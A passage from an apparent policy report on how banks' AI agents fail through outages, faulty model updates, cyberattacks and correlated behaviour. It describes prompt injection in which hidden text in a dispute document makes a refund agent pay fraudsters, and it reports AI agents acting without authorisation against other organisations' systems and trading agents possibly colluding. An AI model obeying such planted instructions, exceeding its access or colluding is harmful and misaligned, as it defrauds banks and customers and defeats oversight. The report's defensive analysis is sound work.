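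Next, the bank maps what each service depends on, including people, processes, technology, premises, information and suppliers. For disputes, the map would show the agent, the model behind it, the cloud it runs in, the customer records it reads and the clerks who could take over. British banks should update their maps at least once a year, and sooner after a significant change. With an agent, that could mean every time somebody changes its permissions or model.

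The bank then sets a tolerance for disruption. The Basel Committee's *Operational resilience* (2026), the current version of the 2021 principles, defines this as the level of disruption a bank is willing to accept, and does not specify a unit. The British definition is stricter, because the bank must set its tolerance at the point where further disruption would endanger the bank or the financial system, and must state it as a length of time. It can add other measures, such as the number of delayed transactions. The tolerance applies even on the busiest day.

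Testing shows whether the bank can stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. A test can be a paper exercise, a simulation or a live trial. It assumes the disruption has already happened, so it examines recovery, not prevention. Banks should also test some scenarios in which they expect to fail, because these show managers where the limits are.

If a test exposes a weakness, the bank has to fix it. Since 31 March 2025, British banks have had to ensure they can stay within their tolerances in such scenarios, even when a supplier causes the failure. The board must approve the list of services, the tolerances and a written self-assessment. EU banks have their own testing duties under DORA.

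Under the British method, a tolerance limits the harm from a single disruption but not how often disruptions happen. An agent that stopped for three hours every week could stay within its tolerance each time and still be out of action for 156 hours a year. Singapore has a binding rule that would prohibit this, since it allows a bank's critical system no more than four hours of unplanned downtime in total in any twelve months.

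### Changes as a leading cause of failure

Past failures of bank technology suggest what is most likely to stop an AI agent from working. The Basel Committee's *Information and communication technology (ICT) risk management*, published on 2 June 2026, covers unintentional incidents. Authorities in 16 jurisdictions took part in the survey behind it, and 12 of them provided observations on incidents from 2022 to 2024.

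| Root cause | Jurisdictions naming it among the most frequent |
|---|---|
| Gaps in change control | 8 |
| Gaps in system design, development and testing | 7 |
| Problems with capacity and performance | 6 |
| Operational failure at an outside supplier | 6 |

A change control gap occurs when someone alters a system or its settings without proper authorisation, review and rigour. The Asian Banker's *Basel Committee flags change management failures as top cause of ICT incidents* calls such gaps the leading cause. They ranked first in the survey, but it counted authorities, not incidents, and the lead over the next cause was a single jurisdiction. Authorities also differ in which incidents banks must report. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that these gaps cause the most incidents. The evidence that changes matter is stronger, because bankers told the Committee that even minor missteps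 in making them can cause outages.

The causes also overlap. In one case that the Committee counts as a supplier failure, operators altered a data centre's cooling system without following their own procedures. The temperature rose, and the resulting emergency shutdown disrupted several major banks. Similarly, in October 2023, a cooling failure at a shared data centre in Singapore cut off customers of DBS and Citibank. Both banks had trouble switching to their backup sites. About 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals failed, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore barred DBS from making non-essential IT changes for six months.

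Moving to a new system is especially risky. The Basel Committee's report describes one failed migration that disrupted services for about 10% of a jurisdiction's population and another that halted critical operations for several days. In one of the case studies, the bank's plan for returning to the old system also failed.

Before changing a system, a bank normally approves and tests the change, schedules it for a quiet time and prepares a way to reverse it. When a developer updates a model, the bank may not be able to do any of this. If nobody at the bank reviewed the update, it looks much like a gap in change control from the bank's side, even if the developer tested it carefully. Developers' changes can also cause outages. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network and disrupted ChatGPT for hours.

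A bank that can choose when to take a new version can, for example, use a canary release, sending only a small share of cases to the new version at first. If the update raises the dispute agent's error rate from 1% to 3%, trying it on 1% of cases adds four wrong decisions a day, compared with 400 if every case went to the new version.

In shadow testing, the new version receives a copy of every real case, but its decisions have no effect. This is safer than a canary release, but it works less well for an agent than for a scoring model. An agent that cannot post a real refund has to choose its next step based on simulated results, so the test may miss mistakes that happen late in a case. The Committee found that banks already struggle to make their test environments match their real systems.

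In 13 of the 15 jurisdictions that answered the question, banks require a documented and tested way to reverse a change, at least for riskier ones. For an agent, this works only while the developer still offers the old model. Switching back also doesn't undo the refunds and refusals the new model has already made.

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that change their operations more often to test more often. For a bank whose agent runs on an outside model, this should mean planning tests around the developer's releases, because the bank can learn little from an annual test about a model released months later.

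### What the Basel Committee has said about AI

The June report treats AI as a tool for banks' technology staff, who use it to find software defects and predict which changes will cause problems. It does not discuss agents that serve customers and may themselves fail, but it warns that relying too much on automation without human oversight can add risk in complex situations. Some bankers told the Committee that their growing use of automation was hard to reconcile with supervisors' expectations of human oversight.

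The Basel Committee's discussions of AI widened over the year. In November 2025, the Committee discussed banks' uses of AI alongside trends in digital fraud. In May 2026, it considered AI models mainly as a cyber security issue (Basel Committee, 2026), and when it released its report in June, it promised to keep monitoring them.

By its meeting in Indonesia on 28 and 29 September, the Basel Committee was also concerned about banks' growing dependence on shared technology and about related risks appearing at many institutions, according to *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas* (Alves, 2026). In November, it reaffirmed information security and reliance on third parties as priorities and discussed AI-related exposures as a financial risk, according to *バーゼル委、流動性原則の的を絞った改定へ市中協議に合意* (AiSeek, 2026).

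The most concrete step came in September, when the Committee decided to review whether its categories of operational loss still suit cyber risk and AI. Banks sort these losses into seven types, including external fraud, system failures and processing errors. If hidden text in a document tricks the dispute agent into paying a refund, the loss could arguably belong to any of those three. Supervisors cannot add up the losses agents cause if each bank classifies them differently.

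Clearer categories would help supervisors count failures but would not help a bank keep operating during one. The Committee does not appear to have set expectations specifically for agents, but its general principles still apply because they cover disruption from any type of operational risk.

### When the dispute agent stops

Suppose the developer's service goes down and the hypothetical bank loses its dispute agent. Cases still arrive at the usual rate of 20,000 a day, or about 833 an hour. The bank has 40 people on duty who can decide disputes by hand. An emergency procedure cuts the time per case from twelve minutes to ten, so together they clear 240 an hour. The bank's tolerance is at most 2,000 waiting cases and 24 hours of disruption.

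The queue grows by 593 cases an hour and passes 2,000 after about 3.4 hours. Other assumptions give different times:

| Staff on duty and conditions | Growth of the queue per hour | Time until 2,000 cases are waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people, ten minutes a case | 593 | 3.4 hours |
| 40 people, twelve minutes a case | 633 | 3.2 hours |
| Nobody | 833 | 2.4 hours |
| 40 people, twice the usual number of cases | 1,427 | 1.4 hours |
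| 125 people, ten minutes a case | 83 | 24 hours |

Having 40 trained people on duty gives the bank only one more hour. To stay below the limit for a full day, it would need 125 people on duty around the clock, or 375 eight-hour shifts. That is about nine-tenths of the staff needed to decide every case by hand, so keeping them all in reserve would cancel most of the agent's savings.

The bank needs a fallback that depends on fewer people. A simple program could provisionally credit customers for smaller claims, as Regulation E allows while a bank investigates. To keep the backlog from growing, the program would have to handle 71% of new claims. If those claims averaged $40, the bank would credit about $570,000 a day. It would still have to investigate each claim later, and it might not recover every unjustified credit. The program would also have to run separately from the agent's model and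 cloud, or it could fail at the same time.

Customers keep waiting after the agent restarts, so a bank that counts only the hours until the restart will underestimate how long the disruption lasts. If the outage lasts 24 hours with 40 people always on duty, about 14,240 cases will be waiting at the end. If the agent can then handle 20% more than its normal volume and the staff keep working, clearing the queue takes another 35 hours. It could take longer if the developer limits each client's requests because they are all catching up at once.

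The bank might decide that its limit of 2,000 cases is too strict, since Regulation E gives it ten business days to investigate and a one-day backlog would not by itself break that deadline. Raising the limit is reasonable if the bank can show that waiting does customers no serious harm, but much harder to justify if its only reason is that it failed the test.

### Whether staff can still do the work

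These figures assume that 40 people still know how to decide a dispute. If a quarter of the team leaves each year and the replacements only ever check the agent's work, after three years 17 of the 40 will have decided a dispute themselves.

Staff who stay may also get worse at handling disputes themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors whose clinics had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. When working without the AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced, but within months of its introduction that had fallen to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, and handling disputes is very different work.

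Banks have a similar problem with their oldest technology. The Basel Committee lists both COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and generative AI among the skills that banks find hard to hire. If a bank discovers during an outage that it lacks people who can decide disputes, it will not be able to hire them the same day.

Regular practice would help. The Basel Committee's principles treat continuity exercises partly as a way to train staff to adapt when something fails. The bank could switch the agent off for two hours on a quiet morning. If cases arrived at the usual rate, about 1,190 would be waiting at the end, well below the limit, so the drill should not disrupt the service.

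Drills alone may not keep clerks fast and accurate, so the bank could also give each clerk a day of manual work a month. If it needs 120 clerks to keep 40 on duty around the clock, this would cost about as much as six full-time staff. That is probably good value, especially as the manual work could also serve as the bank's blind reviews.

Some banks in the Committee's survey run their full computing workload from a backup site for a week or longer. Others hold unscripted exercises in which key staff are unavailable. The hypothetical bank would exceed its limit if it ran its disputes department by hand for even one afternoon.

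### When the agent keeps running but decides wrongly

An agent can also fail while it keeps running. Suppose an update makes the dispute agent refuse valid claims in 5% of cases, which affects 1,000 customers a day. The service stays up and no queue forms, so an alarm based on waiting cases wouldn't go off.

Anthropic had a similar problem in August 2025, when a routine change to how it distributed work among its servers made an existing fault worse. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to one of its Claude models went to the wrong servers. The service kept running but gave poorer answers, and Anthropic took weeks to find the causes of this and two other faults.

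Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority considers a service outside its tolerance if it keeps running without enough integrity, and expects banks to test recovery from such failures as well as from outages. It also recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it. A bank that measures only downtime would miss these failures, so banks also need a limit on wrong decisions and a way to detect them, such as the daily sample of cases that people review.

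Stopping the agent for a day would prevent 1,000 wrongful refusals but leave about 14,240 cases waiting. If the bank weighs only those two harms, stopping is better when a wrongful refusal is more than about 14 times as harmful as a delay. A ratio that high is plausible for customers who would give up on money they are owed, but not for those who would appeal the next day.

A partial stop would usually be better. The agent could keep granting refunds and send staff every claim it would otherwise refuse. If it normally refuses 30% of claims and the fault raises this to 35%, staff receive 292 cases an hour and clear 240. The queue then passes 2,000 after about 39 hours, compared with 3.4 hours with a full stop. This works only if the agent's approvals are still reliable, so the bank would have to check them first.

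The bank then has to find the customers it wronged. If the fault lasted two days, about 2,000 of 14,000 refusals would be wrongful. Reopening all 14,000 at ten minutes each would take about 292 eight-hour shifts. Restoring yesterday's records from a backup, a standard remedy for corrupted data, would also erase the correct decisions made since. With a log of which model version decided each case, staff would at least know where to start and stop looking.

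### European pressure on recovery plans

Ofonagoro reported in *Banks Are Embracing AI* (14 October 2026) that US and European regulators were examining banks' AI agents and their ability to recover from serious operational disruptions. This is consistent with a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks over recovery plans. In banking, a "recovery plan" often means a plan for rebuilding capital after heavy losses, but a bank with plenty of capital can still have an operational failure, such as being unable to process a refund.

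Both authorities can back such pressure with binding rules, the British ones on tolerances and DORA in the EU. An examiner could learn a lot by asking when the bank last ran its disputes service without the agent, how many cases an hour its staff completed, and how long they took to clear the backlog. A bank that has never done this could only estimate how fast its staff would work and how long the backlog would last.

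The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for a bank to fall short of its tolerances, because improving resilience can take time. That allowance makes sense when the change comes from outside the bank. Banks may also claim it for AI agents, but the argument is weaker there because a bank chooses when to deploy an agent and can limit it to fewer cases until the fallback works.

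## AI-enabled attacks on banks and the official response

Outages and faulty updates are accidental, but an attacker can choose the worst moment and damage the backup systems first. In September 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group described how AI might help attackers. Over the following year, more capable models and a series of intrusions made regulators much more worried.

### The G7 statement of September 2025

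The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) wrote its short statement on AI and cybersecurity to raise awareness among banks and authorities. The group said the statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations", so it has even less force than the FSB's voluntary practices. The group distinguished three roles AI can play in an attack.

| Role of AI | The group's examples | At the bank with the card-dispute agent |
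|---|---|---|
| Defending the bank | Detecting fraud and unusual network activity, finding software flaws, summarising incidents, monitoring suppliers | An AI system notices that a clerk's login is opening hundreds of files at night |
| Helping the attacker | Personalised phishing (messages that trick people into giving access), faked voices and video, faster searches for weaknesses, malicious software that changes to avoid detection | An employee gets a call in her manager's voice asking her to reset a password |
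| Being the target | Corrupted data, leaks of sensitive data, prompt injection | A document attached to a dispute contains hidden instructions |

The group also warned that an incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many banks at once. The severity would depend on how critical the service was and how easily banks could replace it. The group expected banks without AI expertise to be especially vulnerable.

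It suggested seven questions for banks:

- Do governance arrangements keep up with new AI risks?
- Did developers build security into AI systems from the start?
- Does the bank check its data sources and track where data came from?
- Does it log and review anomalies?
- Can its systems withstand impersonation and AI-enabled fraud?
- Do its incident plans cover attacks that use AI and incidents specific to AI?
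- How will it get the expertise it needs?

Most of these questions are easy to answer with a yes because the group did not define what is enough. The question about incident plans is harder. A typical plan begins with disconnecting the infected machine, but no machine is infected if a fraudster manipulates the dispute agent through a document. Staff would need to know who can suspend the agent's power to pay refunds on a Sunday night, and how to find the refunds it has already paid.

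The group suggested that authorities build their own expertise, encourage banks' leaders to take an interest, talk to technology companies and researchers, and add AI to existing risk processes.

The statement names agentic AI as a source of new risks but gives no example of a bank's own agent taking a harmful action. It describes prompt injection as a way to manipulate a system's output or extract information. If a bank's agent can post refunds, an attacker may be able to use prompt injection to make it send a payment.

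### The events that alarmed regulators in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave it to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The law firm Linklaters considers the announcement one reason for the financial sector's growing concern about AI and security. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, also mentioned Mythos when she explained why the G7 had agreed in May to exchange more information, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

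Officials' warnings grew stronger in under a year. In September 2025 the G7 group wrote that AI "may be able to" create malware that evades detection. On 15 May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury said that frontier models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at greater speed and lower cost, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI*.

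In July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, reviewed the evidence in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*. It found limited data on real-world use, but consistent signs that the models can discover large numbers of security flaws, many of them serious. To steal money from a bank, an attacker must also get in, reach the right system and move the money out. The ESRB also concluded that agents can carry out an attack without human intervention as part of a larger process, but it did not mean that every stage is autonomous.

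The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not involve a bank, but it was one of several such incidents. According to Martin, security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all led to models acting without authorisation against other organisations' systems. A bank could therefore suffer an intrusion that no criminal planned. Its security staff would find no motive, and the people best placed to stop the attack might work at an AI company that had not yet noticed it.

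In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

AI may have contributed less than this suggests. Security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked Binance AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). If Segal is right, restricting criminals' access to frontier models would have done little to prevent the theft, while tighter permissions on Binance's tool might have helped. One theft at a company that is not a bank is weak evidence about banks,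 but it shows that attackers can use a firm's own AI tool against it.

### Less time to repair software

When a software company discovers a flaw, it publishes a patch, a small update that repairs the flaw. Publication also alerts attackers, so each bank tries to test and install the patch before they can exploit the flaw. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| | Days until attackers can use the flaw | Days until the bank installs the patch | Days exposed |
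|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Attackers use AI | 2 | 30 | 28 |
| The bank also halves its time | 2 | 15 | 13 |

In the last row, the bank works twice as fast as before and is still exposed for longer.

AI also increases the number of flaws that banks have to patch. If a bank can install 120 important patches a month and 100 arrive, it keeps up. If AI tools raise the number arriving to 300, the backlog grows by 180 a month and reaches 1,080 after six months. The bank then has to prioritize, starting with flaws in systems that outsiders can reach or that hold customers' money.

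Installing patches faster carries its own risk, because every patch is a change, and changes are a common cause of outages at banks. If one patch in 200 causes an outage, going from 100 patches a month to 300 raises the number of outages from one to three every two months. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of operational risks for organisations that fail to keep up with faster patching. A bank that skips its tests to keep up could bring down its own payment system. It can reduce that risk by installing each patch on a few less important machines first, but this takes up some of the time saved.

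Defenders can use the same models. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, says that AI strengthens defence but warns that costs may favour attackers. One reason is that an attacker needs only one way in, and a bank that promptly repairs 99% of 300 flaws a month still leaves three open.

Banks have one advantage, because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and a repaired flaw usually stays repaired. According to the bulletin, the pace of recent developments makes it essential to start using frontier models quickly to review code and fix flaws. The most dangerous period may therefore be the next few years, while banks work through decades of old software. However, only the supplier can normally repair software that a bank buys.

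iTnews reports in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* that G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models such as Mythos. Without such a scheme, a bank in Paris or Tokyo might have to search its code for flaws with weaker tools than its American competitors use, even though it faces many of the same attackers.

The main concern in the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) is the "blast radius" of a breach, meaning how much damage it can do. Banks share infrastructure and service providers, so an attack on one company can quickly reach many others. The IMF also warns that private firms have limited incentives to manage cyber risk. Suppose a payment processor could spend $20 million to prevent a breach that would cost it $10 million and its client banks another $100 million. The spending would prevent $110 million in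 losses, but a processor that considered only its own losses would not make the investment.

### Attacks through the bank's own agent

Unlike an ordinary software flaw, an agent's tendency to follow instructions hidden in what it reads has no complete patch yet. Developers can train models to resist more of these instructions, but attackers can respond by trying many versions of them, which AI has made easy to write.

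Suppose fraudsters send the dispute agent 5,000 malicious documents a day and it resists 99.9% of them. Five will still succeed. With a $500 limit on each refund, the bank loses at most $2,500 a day. If the agent could send instant payments of up to $50,000, the same five failures could cost $250,000. A bank that buys a more resistant model should therefore keep the limits it set for the old one.

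Fraudsters may also seek information rather than money. An agent that reads customers' records could reveal an address or a recent payment, which a criminal could use to impersonate the bank when phoning the customer. A cap on refunds would not prevent this, but limiting the agent's access to records would help.

### What the G7 has done since

In the communiqué from their May 2026 meeting in Paris, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors reported that the Cyber Expert Group was mapping the cybersecurity risks and opportunities of AI and would, where appropriate, share more information and identify best practices (G7, 2026).

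The requests G7 leaders made at their Evian summit on 17 June added little to this and created no duties for banks. The *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) repeated, almost word for word, the request that the group share information and identify best practices. The leaders also asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI further with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to existing G7 groups.

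The group has also tested how authorities would work together in a crisis. It finished its latest cross-border exercise on 18 May and announced it in July, according to the US Treasury (2026). Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities rehearsed their response to a large cyber attack across all G7 countries. They tried out improvements to incident response, recovery and crisis communication that the group had identified in earlier exercises, including one in 2024.

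Neither the US Treasury's announcement of the exercise nor the Bank of Canada's (2026) version mentions AI as part of the scenario. Both call the exercise a success without describing what went wrong or how long decisions took, so outsiders cannot judge how well the authorities would cope. The group has adopted a long-term plan to hold such exercises more often.

Some of the G7 Cyber Expert Group's other work would be useful whether or not attackers used AI. In December 2025 the group published principles for collectively responding to and recovering from cyber incidents, according to the US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response* (2025). In January 2026 it set out a plan for moving to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, again without setting regulatory expectations (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2026).

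Exercises that focus on AI are still being planned. Katayama said on 16 October that the G7 intended to hold tabletop drills, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis, but officials had announced no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) reports that the drills would test how quickly authorities detect attacks, exchange information and coordinate, and that the results could lead to new instructions for handling threats. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) compares the planned scenarios to the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years.

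InternetUA reports that whether banks take part in a drill will depend on the scenario. They probably should in most cases, because officials cannot switch off a bank's agent or restore its payment system themselves. Without banks in the drill, officials would have to guess how long those steps take, and they could easily be wrong.

### The FSB chair's letters and cyber practice

In an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, Andrew Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI. He warned that AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and damage confidence across the market, particularly because the financial system relies on so few suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

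According to the FSB's (2026) summary, Bailey asked governments to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models as a priority. He asked financial firms to make sure that they can respond to an attack and recover from it, and that their critical suppliers are resilient. Bailey also wrote that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models (Seers, Reuters). Bank supervisors generally cannot fill that gap, because they have no power over when developers release models.

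The FSB chair's October letter again listed AI among the risks to the financial system, alongside volatile government bond markets and private credit. According to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026), the letter also introduced the final version of the FSB's sound practices, and the FSB expects safe adoption of AI to remain on its agenda next year. The letters were addressed to ministers and governors and do not bind banks.

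The eleventh sound practice in the FSB's June draft is more useful to a bank's security staff. In it, the FSB recommended including AI scenarios in tests and exercises, sharing relevant information, and using AI tools to manage cyber and technology risks. Linklaters expects that supervisors may come to use the sound practices to judge whether firms meet existing obligations.

The hypothetical bank could rehearse an AI scenario that begins with its dispute agent paying refunds to fraudsters while the agent's availability figures look normal. Staff would have to notice the pattern, stop the payments and find the documents that caused them. They would learn more from this than from another rehearsal of a server failure, because the usual alarms would not go off.

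### National texts and binding duties

In their joint statement in May, the British authorities told firms to strengthen their defences and their ability to detect, contain and respond to attacks. They also raised governance and the management of software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance*. Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI* reports that the authorities wanted firms to track weaknesses in suppliers' products and open-source software, and to consider AI defences that react as fast as the attacks.

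The statement clarified and reinforced what the authorities had already told firms, and did not create new rules. But a bank that ignored it and then could not restore an important service in time might break Britain's binding operational resilience rules.

Older rules and guidance in Germany, Australia and Canada cover attacks whether or not the attacker uses AI. In Germany, the financial supervisor BaFin enforces DORA. DORA and its detailed rules require banks to scan for flaws at least weekly in systems that support critical functions. Selected banks must also let testers simulate real attacks on their live systems, normally every three years. A bank that completed such a test in March 2026, just before Anthropic announced Mythos, might not have to repeat it until 2029. In December 2025, BaFin published non-binding guidance on how DORA applies to AI systems.

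Since 2019, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has required banks, under its information security standard CPS 234, to test their defences often enough to keep up with changing threats. This wording suits AI well because banks must test more often as attackers get faster, without any amendment to the standard. Banks must also tell APRA within ten business days about any serious weakness that they do not expect to fix promptly. An Australian bank with a backlog of 1,080 patches might have to report several such weaknesses.

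Canada's supervisor, OSFI, has a guideline on technology and cyber risk, B-13, which took effect in 2024 and covers the timely repair of flaws. OSFI expects banks to follow this guidance, as it does its model risk guideline.

| Text | What it asks of banks on cyber risk | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| G7 statement, 2025 | To consider seven questions about AI | No, and it sets no expectations |
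| FSB chair's letters, 2026 | To prepare to respond and recover, and check that suppliers are resilient | No |
| FSB's eleventh practice, 2026 | To rehearse AI scenarios, share information and use AI tools in defence | No, but supervisors may refer to it |
| British joint statement, 2026 | To detect, contain and repair faster, including at suppliers | No, but binding resilience rules apply |
| DORA, which BaFin enforces | To scan for flaws, test defences and report major incidents | Yes |
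| APRA's CPS 234 | To match testing to the threat, and report incidents and serious weaknesses | Yes |
| OSFI's Guideline B-13 | To manage technology and cyber risks and repair flaws in time | No, but OSFI expects compliance |

The most specific binding duties are therefore the older ones, and the newest texts mostly ask banks to meet them faster.

Existing deadlines for reporting incidents may be too long for AI-enabled attacks. DORA requires a first report within four hours of a bank classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after the bank learns of it. OSFI asks for a report within 24 hours. APRA asks to be notified as soon as possible, but allows up to 72 hours.

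Suppose attackers break into five banks through a shared vendor, reaching another bank every twelve hours. They reach the fifth after 48 hours, a day before the first bank's deadline for reporting the attack to APRA. The first bank could protect the others much better by warning them directly on the first morning, even if it did not yet know how the attackers got in. Banks are often reluctant to do this because an early warning may be wrong or embarrassing, so supervisors could help by making clear that they will not punish banks for warnings given in good faith.

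### How much to automate the defence

The British authorities' advice to respond at the attackers' speed is in tension with the FSB's advice to have people approve an agent's high-risk actions. The IMF warns that attacks and defences at machine speed can outpace human response. If intruders take over a new system every five minutes, they will take over six more in the half hour staff need to agree on a response.

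A defensive agent could disconnect the first system within seconds, but it would sometimes be wrong. If it checked a million events a day and raised a false alarm on 0.01% of them, it would disconnect something needlessly 100 times a day. Disconnecting an employee's laptop would be a nuisance, but disconnecting the system that sends customers' payments even once could cause an outage. Attackers who understood the agent might also trigger it deliberately to make the bank shut down its own services.

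The bank can decide which actions need human approval according to what each would disrupt and how easily staff could undo it. The defensive agent could hold a suspicious payment, lock an account used by another agent or isolate a laptop without approval. Before disconnecting the payment system, it would need approval from a named employee who is on call day and night and can decide within a few minutes. The bank should also test this arrangement in its attack rehearsals, including what happens if that employee does not answer.

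## The risk that many agents act alike

The financial system could be at risk even if every bank in a country tested its agents, capped their payments and rehearsed for attacks. Examiners look at one bank at a time, but some dangers appear only when agents at many banks act alike at the same time. Agents built on the same model may share an error, trading agents may sell together or learn to keep prices high, and customers' agents may all move deposits at once.

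### One model, one mistake

Suppose ten banks each run a dispute agent that has a 1% chance, on any given day, of making a particular error, such as treating a large retailer's genuine charges as fraud. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more banks make it on the same day is about 2 in 100 million, or roughly once in 100,000 years. If all ten errors have one cause, such as a flaw in a shared model, the chance that all ten banks err together is 1%, or three or four days a year.

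In both cases, each bank would make an error on 1% of days, and the average number of errors across all ten banks would be the same.

Most real cases probably fall between these extremes, but even a little sharing has a large effect. If a tenth of each bank's errors come from the shared cause, five or more banks err together on about 0.1% of days, or about once in three years.

Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the formal argument, made in 2021, that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors. Language models come fairly close to that. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model answered 50 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical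 errors. The figure ranged from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral one. At the average correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.68). A simulated market of ten agents did no better than one agent alone. The market was right 67.6% of the time and the single agent 70.2%, a gap within the margin of error.

How alike models look depends partly on how they are compared. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measure of similarity needs a baseline for what independence would look like and a choice of which models and questions to include. For example, two banks' dispute agents may both fail on a case because the retailer's name is ambiguous rather than because they share a model. The retailer would suffer just as much, but moving one bank to another developer would not help.

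### Trading agents that sell together

When a price falls, some investors sell to limit their losses, which pushes the price down further. If each 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause another 0.5% fall, an initial 1% fall leads to further falls of 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. If traders react more alike, so that each 1% fall causes another 0.9%, the total is 10%, even though every trader may be following a sensible rule.

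Human traders also herd. After the outbreak of war with Iran in early 2026, some hedge funds unwound common positions in British government bonds. Hedge funds reduced their net borrowing against these bonds by £19 billion, or 21%, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The market absorbed the sales. Critics of AI trading therefore need to show that agents would be worse than people, but the best-known experiment on the subject suggests the opposite.

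Hansen and Lee (2025) reran a study that other economists had conducted with financial professionals, using language models as the traders. Each participant gets a private clue about an asset's value and can see what others have done. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the agents followed their own clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans. Information cascades, in which traders ignore their own clue and follow the crowd, made up 0–9% of the agents' decisions and roughly 20% of the humans'.

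This is good evidence that agents don't simply copy one another, but they can act alike without copying. In the experiment, the private clues give traders separate information. In a real market, a hundred agents running on one model may read the same news report, independently draw the same conclusion, and all sell.

Several experiments have tested whether agents create bubbles, in which prices rise far above what an asset is worth. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), most models traded close to the asset's actual worth. GPT-3.5 inflated prices without a clear crash, and Mistral and Grok 2 drove prices up modestly, but these bubbles were weaker than those people usually create in such experiments. The agents also finished with more similar portfolios than people do, which suggests that they used similar strategies.

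*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that when frontier models failed to push a wrong price back towards the asset's true value, they tended to fail at the same time, and that this correlation was stronger among more capable models. Yet in every model family, adding more AI traders brought the price closer to the true value. Whether AI traders make a market safer may therefore depend on whether one cares more about ordinary days or the rare day when they all fail together.

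*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found that agents were worse than people at reaching the competitive price in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. This may be because agents trade sensibly when they can calculate what an asset is worth, but are worse at discovering a price by bargaining. Nobody can calculate the true value of a real share with much confidence, so the bubble experiments may overstate how sensibly agents would trade in real markets.

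*Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that the calm results may also reflect how similar the agents in past experiments were. Its own laboratory markets have six traders and fifty periods, and some of them mix different models. TwinMarket simulated up to 1,000 investors, and optimistic beliefs spread among them until they produced bubbles, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of this research. The survey also describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in the text they were given, and real trading agents would read such ratings all day.

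None of this research shows what would happen in a crisis. The survey found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that no experiment has yet tested whether agents herd more when markets are under stress. Lenders force many real investors to sell by demanding their money back, but simulated traders face no such demands.

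### Agents that learn to keep prices high

Trading agents could also harm a market by competing too little. Banks that act as market makers offer to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. If their agents learned not to undercut one another, the gap would widen and every investor would pay more to trade. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

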